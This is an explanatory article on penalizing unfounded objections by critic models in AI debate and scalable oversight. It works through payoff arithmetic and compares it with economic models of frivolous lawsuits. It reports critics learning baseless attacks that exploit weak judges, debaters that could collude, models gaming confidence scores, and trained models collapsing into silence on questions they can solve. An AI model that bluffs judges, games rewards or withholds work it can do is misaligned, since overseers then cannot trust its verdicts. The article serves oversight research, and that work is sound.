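# Penalizing Unfounded Objections in AI Debate and Adversarial Oversight

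## Objections in AI oversight and what makes one unfounded

AI debate is a way of supervising an AI system in which a second system argues against the first one's work and a judge decides which is right. The judge may be a person or an AI model weaker than the two debaters. Debate is part of a field called scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines this field as the search for training methods that use AI's growing abilities to help people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than themselves. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) The proposer is the AI whose answer, proof or code is being examined. The critic is the AI that may object, and an objection is a claim to the judge that the work, or one step in it, is wrong.

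Critics sometimes object without good reason. A designer has to decide whether to penalize a critic when its objection does not hold up, and whether the penalty should depend on the judge's ruling or on the grounds the critic had. If there is a penalty, the designer also has to work out how large it can be before critics stop raising sound objections along with baseless ones.

### Why a weaker judge needs a critic

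Training an AI model on open-ended work requires someone to grade its attempts. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) points out that fully checking a program or a set of factual claims takes a lot of effort and expertise. A careless grader will give some wrong marks, and the model may learn from them to produce work that looks right to the grader but is wrong in the places the grader tends not to check.

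Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques for the grader to read. This approach assumes that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. In one of their artificial tasks, a model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique identifies one wrong digit and gives its correct value. In another, the model assigns true or false to each variable in a long logical formula, and a critique identifies one clause that the assignment leaves unsatisfied. A person can check that clause in seconds without searching the whole formula. The assumption fails when a model can tell that an answer is faulty but cannot explain the fault in a way a person could check, so Saunders and colleagues treated recognizing a fault and explaining it as separate skills.

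*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two AI agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge names the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Because each statement answers the one before it, the judge follows only a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They leave it to experiments to show where this claim holds.

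The same narrowing could in principle let a person judge a proof thousands of pages long. One agent names a lemma as the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to an inference simple enough for the judge to check. The objector cannot then switch to another lemma, because it has already committed to where the first error is.

A shorter format stops after one proposal and one critique. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) uses it on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. The proposer writes a solution to the problem, and the critic reads both and writes a short critique. A weaker model then reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. Some versions add a rebuttal by the proposer.

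Irving and colleagues write the two-move game as the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x the proposal, y the objection and H the judge's procedure. It means that there is some proposal the judge accepts whatever objection the critic raises. In this idealized game baseless objections do no harm, because the critic may try any y and the judge reliably and effortlessly rejects the bad ones. There is a case for a penalty when the judge makes mistakes or when judging takes a lot of time or effort.

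### How a ruling becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When there is no answer key, the reward has to come from the judge's ruling. Kenton and colleagues collect eight independent votes from their judge model on each exchange. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

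The proposer's and critic's rewards always add up to one, so whatever one gains the other loses. This constant-sum reward differs from the zero-sum reward in the original debate proposal only by a fixed shift, which does not affect which strategies are best.

Under this reward, a critic that faces a correct solution receives 0 if it agrees with the solution and all eight votes go to the proposer. If it invents an objection, it still receives 0 when no votes change and receives 0.125 when one does, so there is no added penalty for being wrong. In one version of the critic's instructions, Kenton and colleagues did tell it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only flaws that change the answer, but the ruling-based reward included no term for following those instructions. In several training experiments, critics have learned to make baseless attacks under rewards of this kind.

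A designer can make the two agents' interests less opposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a format in which the critic declares whether it agrees or disagrees with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. A critic can then gain by rightly endorsing good work. Irving and colleagues avoided this kind of format because agents that can win together may collude on statements that sound consistent but are false, and neither agent has a motive to expose them.

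They also noticed that plain win-or-lose scoring encourages a player who expects to lose to gamble, as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. In debate, the gamble may be a search for a subtle point that turns out to matter, which is welcome, or it may be a bluff. A graded score, in which a worse argument earns less, would discourage gambles that make the average result worse, though it would make judging harder.

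### Four ways an objection can fail

One flawed proof is enough to show the main ways in which an objection can go wrong. Let N be a number several hundred digits long that ends in 7. It is in fact the product of two large primes, but the proposer offers a proof that N is itself prime:

1. N ends in 7, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it.
2. No prime up to a certain number X divides N.
3. No prime larger than X and smaller than N divides N.

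At least one of steps 2 and 3 must be false. The core of the example comes from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which reports problems that appeared when people played the debate game.

An objection can be false. For example, a critic might say that step 1 fails because N is even, which anyone can disprove by checking N's last digit.

An objection can be unfounded because it is unsupported. For example, a critic might pick step 3 at random and declare it wrong without offering a factor or a reason.

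An objection can be true but immaterial. Suppose the proposer remarks in passing that N has 616 digits when it has 617. A critic who points this out is correct, but the error doesn't affect the proof.

Finally, an objection can be true but impossible to demonstrate to this judge. The critic has run a primality test, which can fairly quickly show that a number has factors without revealing any of them. The result means that step 2 or step 3 is false, but the critic cannot say which, because telling reliably would amount to factoring N, a far harder calculation. A judge who cannot follow the test hears only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound proof.

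Barnes and Christiano call the general difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. They do not think the prime-number case would defeat debate in practice, because an honest critic might convince the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worry more about long physics arguments with no obviously suspicious step. An expert may be justified in rejecting such an argument based on experience that no layperson could check in a reasonable time.

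An objection is unfounded if the critic makes it without adequate support, whether or not a flaw exists. The random attack on step 3 is unfounded, and so is the claim that N is even, which the critic could have checked by looking at N. The complaint about the digits is well supported but useless. The objection based on the primality test is well founded even if the judge rejects it.

### Charging for the ruling or for the grounds

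Suppose now that both prime factors of N are larger than X. Step 2 is then true and step 3 is false, so the critic that attacked step 3 at random was right. Another critic objects to step 2 with 90 percent confidence, correctly pointing out that nine in ten numbers from the program that generated N have a prime factor below X. This objection is wrong despite the critic's careful reasoning.

Someone then gives the judge the two factors, so both rulings are accurate. An outcome-based penalty applies whenever the judge rejects an objection, so it falls on the careful critic and spares the guesser. A support-based penalty applies only when the objection lacked adequate grounds, whatever the ruling, so here it falls on the guesser.

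| Objection | Outcome-based penalty | Support-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate grounds, judge upholds it | no charge | no charge |
| Adequate grounds, judge rejects it | charge | no charge |
| Inadequate grounds, judge upholds it | no charge | charge |
| Inadequate grounds, judge rejects it | charge | charge |

The outcome-based penalty is much easier to run because it needs only the ruling that training already produces. A support-based penalty also needs a finding about what the critic had reason to believe when it objected, and that finding must come from the same judge whose weakness was the reason for having a critic. In the primality test example, an outcome-based rule penalizes the critic for the judge's limits, and a support-based rule avoids this only if the judge can at least recognize the test as good evidence.

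Courts have faced the same choice, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. EEOC* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, had sued a company over a worker's complaint of racial discrimination. The agency lost because the complaint no longer counted as pending when Congress gave it power to sue on pending complaints. The company then sought its legal fees from the agency, arguing that a winning defendant should normally recover them. The agency argued that a loser should pay only if it had sued in bad faith.

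The Court accepted neither position. A losing plaintiff in such a case pays if its claim was "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation", even if it sincerely believed the claim. Losing alone does not show that a claim had no foundation. Decisive facts may emerge only at trial, and the law may change during the case, so the Court warned that reasoning backward from the result could discourage "all but the most airtight claims". The agency paid nothing because its reading of the statute was mistaken but not frivolous. Because this rule depends on the claim's support, no one has to establish the loser's motives.

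### What false alarms and missed flaws cost

A false alarm is an objection to work that is in fact correct. It uses up the judge's effort, and if the judge believes it, good work goes to waste. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put these costs into a formula for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer. The reviewer should show a programmer those findings that maximize

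P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where each P is a probability and each C an amount of benefit or cost. The programmer pays for verification whether or not the finding is right. That is why an accurate but trivial comment can have negative value: the complaint about N's digits is certain to be correct, saves nothing and still takes someone's time to read. C(saved) is also the price of a missed flaw, a real error to which the critic does not object. In working software that price may be a security hole.

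The trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones changes in training, because the model learns from every ruling. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, since it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Trębacz and colleagues also accept over-sensitive checkers in training, but they want a reviewer that works with people to err in the other direction, because people will stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

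Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter companion to the research paper of the same title. After training, they keep only the proposer's first response and discard the critic's contributions. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney who makes the strongest available case regardless of the truth. In their view, the method still works as intended when the critic lies, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They add that crude attempts by the critic to sway the judge are a real drawback.

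This is probably the best argument against any penalty in training, but it holds only if the judge is harder to persuade of an invented flaw than of a real one. If invented flaws persuade the judge as often as real ones do, the proposer's reward no longer depends on whether its work is correct. Withholding a reward can also do harm. If baseless objections succeed mainly against long or unfamiliar solutions, the proposer learns to avoid such solutions even when they are correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which a code generator becomes overly cautious or stylized to please its checker.

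## How a penalty changes the decision to object

Suppose a critic suspects a flaw and has to decide whether to raise it. If it objects and the judge agrees, it earns a reward R. If the judge rejects the objection, it pays a penalty L. Silence earns nothing. Let p be the chance that the judge will uphold the objection. On average, objecting pays

pR − (1 − p)L

This is more than zero when p(R + L) > L. A critic that cares only about its average reward therefore objects when

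p > L / (R + L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. It depends only on the ratio of L to R, so R can stay at 1 in the examples.

| Penalty L (with R = 1) | Break-even probability | Average payoff of an objection with a 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

Any objection that might succeed is worth raising when there is no penalty, but a penalty of 3 makes the critic drop some objections that would probably have succeeded.

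The same arithmetic applies to anyone who can either make a claim or keep quiet. Economists applied it to lawsuits long before anyone applied it to AI, and Chow published a version in 1970 for recognition systems that can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, want AI tests to print the rule in their instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points, so that answering pays only for a model more than t confident. For t = 0.75 this formula gives a penalty of 3, as in the table. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

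### When the judge makes mistakes

A critic's chance of winning differs from its chance of being right because judges make mistakes. Let s be the probability that the judge upholds an objection when the flaw is real, and f the probability that the judge upholds one when the work is correct.

A critic that is certain of a real flaw wins with probability s. It will still speak up if sR − (1 − s)L is positive, which means that L must be below R·s/(1 − s). A critic that knows the work is correct and invents a flaw wins with probability f. To make that unprofitable, L must be above R·f/(1 − f). A workable penalty lies between the two limits:

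R·f/(1 − f) < L < R·s/(1 − s)

Since x/(1 − x) grows with x, such a penalty exists only if s is greater than f. Otherwise, any penalty large enough to stop a critic from inventing objections also stops a critic that is certain and right from objecting. A similar condition applies to training against a faulty checker. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a result by Rad and colleagues that such training makes a model worse exactly when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

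Suppose a judge upholds real objections with probability s = 0.8 and invented ones with probability f = 0.3, and an upheld objection earns a reward of R = 1. To deter invented objections without deterring real ones, the penalty for a rejected objection must lie between 0.3/0.7, about 0.43, and 0.8/0.2, which is 4. If f rises to 0.6, the lower limit rises to 1.5. A penalty of 1, which was enough when f was 0.3, is then too low, because each invented objection earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.

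Most critics are unsure whether there is a flaw. If a critic believes with probability q that the flaw is real, its chance of winning is p = qs + (1 − q)f. Setting p equal to the break-even probability and solving for q gives the lowest q at which objecting is worthwhile.

| Penalty L (with R = 1) | Judge never errs | s = 0.8, f = 0.3 | s = 0.8, f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | objects to everything |
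| 2 | 67% | 73% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

A penalty of L = 3 falls within the limits for both imperfect judges. But when the judge has f = 0.3, critics stay silent unless they are at least 90 percent sure, so a designer who checks only the limits may lose most of the useful objections.

Both s and f vary for a given judge. A bluffing critic will choose the kind of bluff the judge most often believes, so the lower limit depends on the best available bluff rather than the average one. The upper limit depends on the kind of flaw. In the prime-number example, s equals f for a judge who cannot follow the primality test, so no penalty based on the ruling can separate an honest critic from a dishonest one.

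Judges also differ a lot. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often several language models accept right and wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems without an answer key. Counting every rejection as an upheld objection gives s and f for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, s is 0.52 and f is 0.25, so a workable penalty lies between 0.33 and 1.08. For Gemma-3-12B, s is 0.24 and f is 0.03, which puts the limits at 0.03 and 0.31, so no single penalty suits both judges. Zhou's judges saw no critiques, and a good critique would presumably raise s, so the exact limits matter less than the distance between them. The limits can also move, since the gap between s and f shrank when a model was trained to get such a judge's approval.

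### Setting the penalty from what errors cost

The limits leave a wide range, which can be narrowed by comparing the harm from the two kinds of error. Suppose that objecting to a real flaw is worth 4 to the people who rely on the work, and that a false alarm does them 1 unit of harm. If the critic assigns probability q to the flaw being real, its objection is worth 4q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above 20 percent. Above that threshold, they want the critic to object even if it is probably wrong.

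The designer then has to find the penalty at which a critic with a 20 percent belief breaks even. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the critic's chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. Setting L/(1 + L) equal to 0.4 gives L = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

The right penalty L depends heavily on f, the rate at which the judge accepts invented flaws. With the same social costs, L is 0.25 if the judge never errs and 1.78 if f is 0.6. Small errors in measuring f also matter. If the designer sets L at 0.67 believing that f is 0.3, but f is really 0.4, an invented flaw wins 40 percent of the time and breaks even, so the penalty no longer deters it.

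The example also treats the 4 and the 1 as averages over the judge's possible rulings. If a real flaw is worth 4 only when the judge upholds the objection, its average worth falls to 3.2. The desired threshold then rises to about 24 percent and the penalty to about 0.72. Both changes are small compared with the effect of f.

Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general AI tests, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Someone who runs one code reviewer for one company can estimate the harm more easily, but would still need to measure s and f on cases where the truth is known.

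### What silence pays

So far silence has paid zero. In a constant-sum contest, though, a critic that concedes usually loses, and then a penalty for losing may do nothing. Let N be the payoff for silence. Objecting beats silence when pR − (1 − p)L > N, which gives

p > (L + N) / (R + L)

If the critic is penalized as much for conceding as for a failed objection, N equals −L and the break-even probability is zero. The critic then objects to everything, whether L is 1 or 100. The gap between the scores for staying silent and for failing deters the critic, so a designer has to score silence, or explicit agreement, higher than a failed objection.

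A reward for silence can replace a penalty for failure. With R = 1, no penalty and a reward of 0.5 for silence, the break-even probability is 50 percent, the same as with a penalty of 1 and no reward for silence. A designer can also combine the two. One scheme tested in *I-CALM* (Zong et al., 2026) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70 percent sure. *TIAR* (2026) also varies the reward for silence with the difficulty of the question. Declining to answer earns +1 if all of the model's attempts at the question fail and −1 if they all succeed.

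The danger of rewarding silence unconditionally is that a critic can collect the reward without reading the work. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this trade-off by training small language models to inspect Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. A model could call a function correct, which always earned b because no test can prove a program right. Or it could call the function buggy and give an input that should make it fail, which earned r if a test confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. With L = 0, N = b and R = r, the formula above becomes p > b/r, where p is the chance that the model's counterexample works.

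The prediction held up fairly well across seven training settings, which included logic problems and grade-school mathematics. No model abandoned the honest option if its initial success rate was above b/r. Six of the seven settings had a lower payoff at which every run abandoned it, ending with at most 3 percent honest verdicts.

In one logic setting, all four runs that started 5 percent below the break-even point first moved toward bluffing and then recovered, because training on checked answers had raised the models' success rate. When Bottman and Oblomkov instead rewarded objections by lottery, with the same average reward at the start, every run that started below the break-even point collapsed. So a reward for objections helps more when the judge checks them, because the critic then gets better at finding flaws.

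Rewarding objections too heavily caused the opposite failure, in which models objected to correct code. When r was about three times what the break-even rule requires, two code models judged only 45 and 52 percent of correct functions to be correct after 100 training steps, down from 80 and 74 percent. The arithmetic does not predict this, because no counterexample works against a correct function and calling it buggy earns nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that training on buggy functions makes the model more likely to say "buggy" in general. When they left correct functions out of training, one model soon called none of them correct. Each code result comes from a single run of a model with under four billion parameters, so the percentages are rough. Still, their explanation is a reason to include plenty of sound work in a critic's training and to reward the critic for not objecting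 to it.

### Whether models follow the arithmetic

The break-even rule describes how an ideal critic decides, but language models often depart from it. Most of the evidence comes from models deciding whether to answer a question, which is equivalent to deciding whether to object.

Telling a model about a penalty may not help. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions with penalties for wrong answers that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering nearly everything, even at penalties where not answering was clearly better. They also stated their confidence, and on a very hard set of questions, all ten would have scored better if an outside program had applied the break-even rule to those stated confidences to decide when to answer.

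Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models respond far more to the wording of the instructions than to the numbers in them. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better. Moon reports a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75 and 90 percent they all scored worse than a model that never answers.

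Training on the penalty has a stronger effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15 percent wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2 percent, and the models skipped 60 to 95 percent of the hard puzzles but only 5 to 10 percent of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether. Answering at that penalty breaks even at about 95 percent confidence, so an ideal solver would still have answered any puzzle it was nearly sure of.

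Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a collapse can happen. If answering everything loses points on average, training pushes the model toward silence, and the silence spreads from questions it cannot answer to questions it can. As answers become rare, the model gets less of the feedback that might lead it to answer again. Developers usually add a term that keeps a model close to its original behavior, but in this setting the term's effect fades at the same rate as the feedback. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in one test had stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve.

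They also found that a common training method can change the effective size of the penalty. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times, and the method rescales each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the penalty is 4.5 and one attempt in a group of eight objects while the other seven stay silent. The objection's rescaled score is −2.65 if it fails and +2.65 if it succeeds and earns 1. The division removes the difference in size between the penalty and the reward, so the penalty acts as if it were 1 and the break-even probability drops from 82 to 50 percent. This happens when objections are rare, and a large penalty tends to make them rare. A designer who has carefully worked out L should therefore check how the training method rescales it.

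Training with a fixed penalty also teaches the model a fixed threshold for objecting. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that adapting to a change in how harmful errors are then generally requires retraining the model or choosing another one.

### Asking the critic for a probability

Alternatively, the critic can state the probability that the flaw is real and be scored on that number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating its true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the flaw is real and 0 otherwise.

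Suppose a critic assigns a probability of 0.7 to a flaw being real. If it reports 0.7, its penalty is 0.09 when the flaw is real and 0.49 when it is not, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1, the penalty is 0 when the flaw is real and 1 when it is not, for an average of 0.30. If it reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way. In general, the average penalty for reporting q is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest when q is 0.7. A critic that finds no flaw can report a number near zero and expect almost no penalty, so it has no incentive to invent a flaw.

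Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of penalties that each have a single threshold. The Brier score works as if someone drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, lodged the objection if the critic's stated probability was above it, and applied the matching penalty. Because the threshold could fall anywhere, the critic has to be accurate at every level of belief. The designer can choose the threshold after training and change it as the consequences of errors change. Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement to fix the collapse into silence. The model always reports its confidence during training, and the threshold applies only when the system is in use.

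A critic that chooses its own objection and is scored only on the probability it states can get a perfect score by making an absurd objection and giving it a probability of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address the same problem in question answering by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. A model that states its true belief p then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct score higher on average. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was about the same (62 against 63 percent).

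A logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. A model that is 50% confident in its best answer would lose 0.69 on average by reporting that confidence, more than the 0.5 it expects to gain for correctness. It would score higher by giving a deliberately nonsensical answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards, in which the reward for correctness can vary with stated confidence, and reports that models game the confidence score on practical datasets.

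Judge error is still a problem under a scoring rule. If the score depends on the judge's ruling, the critic learns to predict the ruling. Suppose the judge finds a flaw with probability s = 0.8 when there is one and f = 0.3 when there isn't. A critic certain of a flaw should then report 0.8, and one certain that the work is correct should report 0.3. A designer who knows s and f can convert these reports back into the critic's beliefs about the flaw. If s equals f, every critic reports the same number regardless of its beliefs, so the designer can't recover them.

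### Several critics

Adding critics catches more flaws but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a system discards a piece of work if any of m critics rejects it. Let γ be the highest chance that any one critic rejects sound work, and β the lowest chance that any one critic rejects unsound work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives two bounds. The probability of discarding sound work is at most mγ, because the chance that at least one critic rejects it cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of doing so. If the critics are independent, unsound work survives with probability at most (1 − β)^m.

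With γ = 0.02 and β = 0.3, a single check looks cautious and rather weak. Repeating it gives these limits:

| Checks m | Sound work discarded, at most | Unsound work surviving, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 40% | 0.08% |

Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals are flawed and that ten independent checks examine each proposal, with error rates exactly at these limits. Each check wrongly rejects a sound proposal only one time in fifty, but together the ten checks discard about 16 of the 90 sound proposals. They also catch nearly all the flawed ones, but most of the proposals they discard are sound.

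When a judge rules on each objection, γ and β include only the objections that the judge upholds. If ten critics object to everything, and the judge has f = 0.3 and makes independent mistakes, at least one baseless objection would succeed against 97 percent of sound work. Deterring such objections therefore becomes more important as the number of critics grows.

Real checks are rarely independent. In Zhou's experiments, three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent. At the extreme, ten checks that always make the same mistakes perform no better than one, so 70 percent of unsound work survives and false rejections stay at 2 percent. Adding similar critics may therefore cause fewer false alarms than the bound allows, but it also catches fewer flaws than the formula predicts.

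Sunkaraneni and colleagues saw a hint of the trade-off on 500 software-repair tasks, with five critic votes on each candidate repair. The system solved 76.4 percent of tasks when it kept every repair that at least one critic had approved, and 76.0 percent when it required approval from all five. The difference is in the direction the bound predicts, but it is only two tasks, which is weak evidence by itself.

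Using several critics also changes each critic's incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) lists free-riding, needless escalation and cascades in which one critic's false alarm sets off others. Free-riding can arise when critics split the reward. At R = 1 and L = 0.67, the break-even probability is 40 percent. If five critics report the same flaw and share the reward, each earns 0.2, and the break-even probability rises to 77 percent. A critic that expects others to report a flaw may then keep quiet about it, even if it would have reported the flaw alone. Giving all five the full reward, however, rewards four objections that add no new information for the judge.

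## Economic models of frivolous lawsuits

Economists have two main explanations for why people file lawsuits they are almost sure to lose, even though going to court costs money. The plaintiff may expect the defendant to settle, which means paying to end the suit before trial, or may hope that the court will make a mistake. Usually only the second explanation applies to AI debate, because a critic can benefit from a judge's mistake but usually has no one to settle with.

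Bone's *Modeling Frivolous Suits* calls a suit frivolous if the plaintiff files it knowing facts that leave it with almost no merit, or without a reasonable investigation that would have uncovered such facts. This definition does not depend on the chance of winning, so a baseless suit is frivolous even if a gullible jury is likely to accept it. An unfounded objection is similar, except that Bone excuses a plaintiff who files without investigating and turns out to be right.

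### Suing to get a settlement

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) starts with a case in which both sides know how weak the suit is. The plaintiff files a claim and demands a sum of money. The defendant can pay, prepare a defense, or do nothing and lose by default. If the defendant prepares a defense, the plaintiff either drops the suit or takes it to trial.

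In their example, filing costs $25, a defense costs $200, and a trial would cost the plaintiff another $100. The plaintiff has a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. The plaintiff would never go to trial for an average of $10, and the defendant knows this. But the defendant has to spend $200 on a defense to make the plaintiff quit, and would lose $1,000 by doing nothing. If the plaintiff demands $180, paying is the defendant's cheapest option. A nuisance suit is profitable whenever filing costs less than defending and defending costs less than the award.

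The same mechanism helps some people with good claims. Suppose a plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost $250. The claim is worth $210 on average, which is less than the cost of the trial, so this plaintiff would not go to trial either, but could still get up to $200 in a settlement.

Bone doubts that this explains much frivolous litigation. When both sides know that a suit is baseless, the defendant may need to file only a short formal reply, which keeps the settlement small. A company that faces many such suits can also refuse to settle the first few and get a reputation for fighting.

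Weak suits are a bigger problem when the defendant can't tell them from strong ones. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) models a plaintiff who files at no cost and a defendant who makes one offer or none. The plaintiff then accepts, drops the suit or goes to trial. The defendant knows how such suits vary in value but not what this one is worth. A higher offer avoids more trials but pays more to plaintiffs who would have accepted less or dropped the suit.

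Suppose a trial is worth between 0 and 100 to a sound claimant after costs, with every value equally likely, and that a trial costs the two sides 40 in total. If every suit is sound, Bebchuk's formula gives an offer of 40, and the 60 percent of claimants who expect more from a trial refuse it. If one suit in five is a bluff, the offer falls to 15 and 85 percent of sound claimants go to trial. Once more than two suits in seven are bluffs, the defendant offers nothing, so bluffers get nothing and every sound claimant has to go to trial.

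Avery Katz's 1990 model adds the decision to file. Bone illustrates it with a shopper who trips over his own shoelaces in a grocery store and considers claiming that he slipped on a puddle. If the shopper files, the store owner makes a single settlement offer, and the shopper accepts it, drops the claim or goes to trial. Filing costs $1,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000. A genuine claimant has an 80 percent chance of winning $50,000, so a trial is worth $30,000 to him after trial costs, and he will settle for that amount. The faker will not lie under oath, so he would drop the claim before trial.

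A trial against a genuine claimant costs the owner $50,000 on average. Settling therefore saves $20,000 when the claim is genuine and wastes $30,000 when it is fake. If fakers make up less than 40 percent of potential claimants, the owner does best by settling with everyone, and every faker files.

With more fakers than that, the owner and the fakers both have to act unpredictably. If half of the potential claimants are fakers, about two thirds of them file, which makes 40 percent of the suits fake and leaves the owner indifferent between settling and refusing. The owner settles about 3 percent of the claims, just enough to repay a faker's $1,000 filing cost on average, so about 97 percent of genuine claimants go to trial.

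In Katz's model, surprisingly, a higher filing cost does not deter fakers. If filing costs $3,000, the owner settles 10 percent of claims instead of 3 percent, and two thirds of the fakers still file. If fewer fakers filed, the owner would go back to settling with everyone, and filing would become attractive again.

Bone adds a model in which the defendant knows whether the suit has merit and the plaintiff has to investigate to find out. Some plaintiffs sue without investigating, even when they have plenty of time, the cost is moderate, and they know a baseless suit never earns a settlement or a win. This is the closest legal parallel to a critic that objects without reading the work.

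### Who pays the legal costs

Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs whatever the result. Under the English rule, called the British rule in most of these papers, the loser pays both sides' costs.

The English rule eliminates nuisance suits in Rosenberg and Shavell's model. The defendant can prepare the $200 defense, wait for the plaintiff to quit and recover the money, so he has no reason to settle. The plaintiff with a 70 percent chance of winning $300 does better than before. Losing would now cost this plaintiff $450, but the chance of losing is only 30 percent, so a trial is worthwhile. The defendant would lose $525 on average at trial and is willing to pay the full $300 to avoid it.

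When there is no settlement, the effect of fee-shifting depends on the size of the legal costs. Bebchuk and Chang (1994), in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, derive the lowest chance of winning at which a plaintiff will sue. Suppose the award is 100 and each side's costs are 20. Under the American rule, a plaintiff gains 80 by winning and pays 20 after losing, so the break-even probability is 20/(80 + 20), or 20 percent. Under the English rule, a plaintiff gains 100 by winning and pays both sides' costs of 40 after losing, so the break-even probability is 40/(100 + 40), or about 29 percent.

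| Lowest chance of winning at which suing pays (award of 100) | Costs of 20 each | Costs of 50 each | Costs of 60 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| English rule | 29% | 50% | 55% |
| Only a losing plaintiff pays both sides' costs | 33% | 67% | 75% |

When each side's costs are 60, the English rule makes plaintiffs more willing to sue. It raises the loss from a failed suit from 60 to 120, but it raises the gain from a successful one proportionally more, from 40 to 100. If both sides have equal costs, the two rules make plaintiffs equally willing to sue when total costs equal the award.

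The last row of the table shows a rule that gives winners no extra gain. Penalizing a critic for failed objections while leaving its reward for successful ones unchanged works the same way. Such a rule discourages more claims than the American rule does whenever the award is large enough for anyone to sue.

### Raising awards and penalties together

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, ask whether losing plaintiffs should pay a penalty if the award to winners can be raised at the same time. They look for the award and penalty that minimize litigation spending while deterring harm equally well, and they measure deterrence by what a defendant expects to lose in awards and legal costs.

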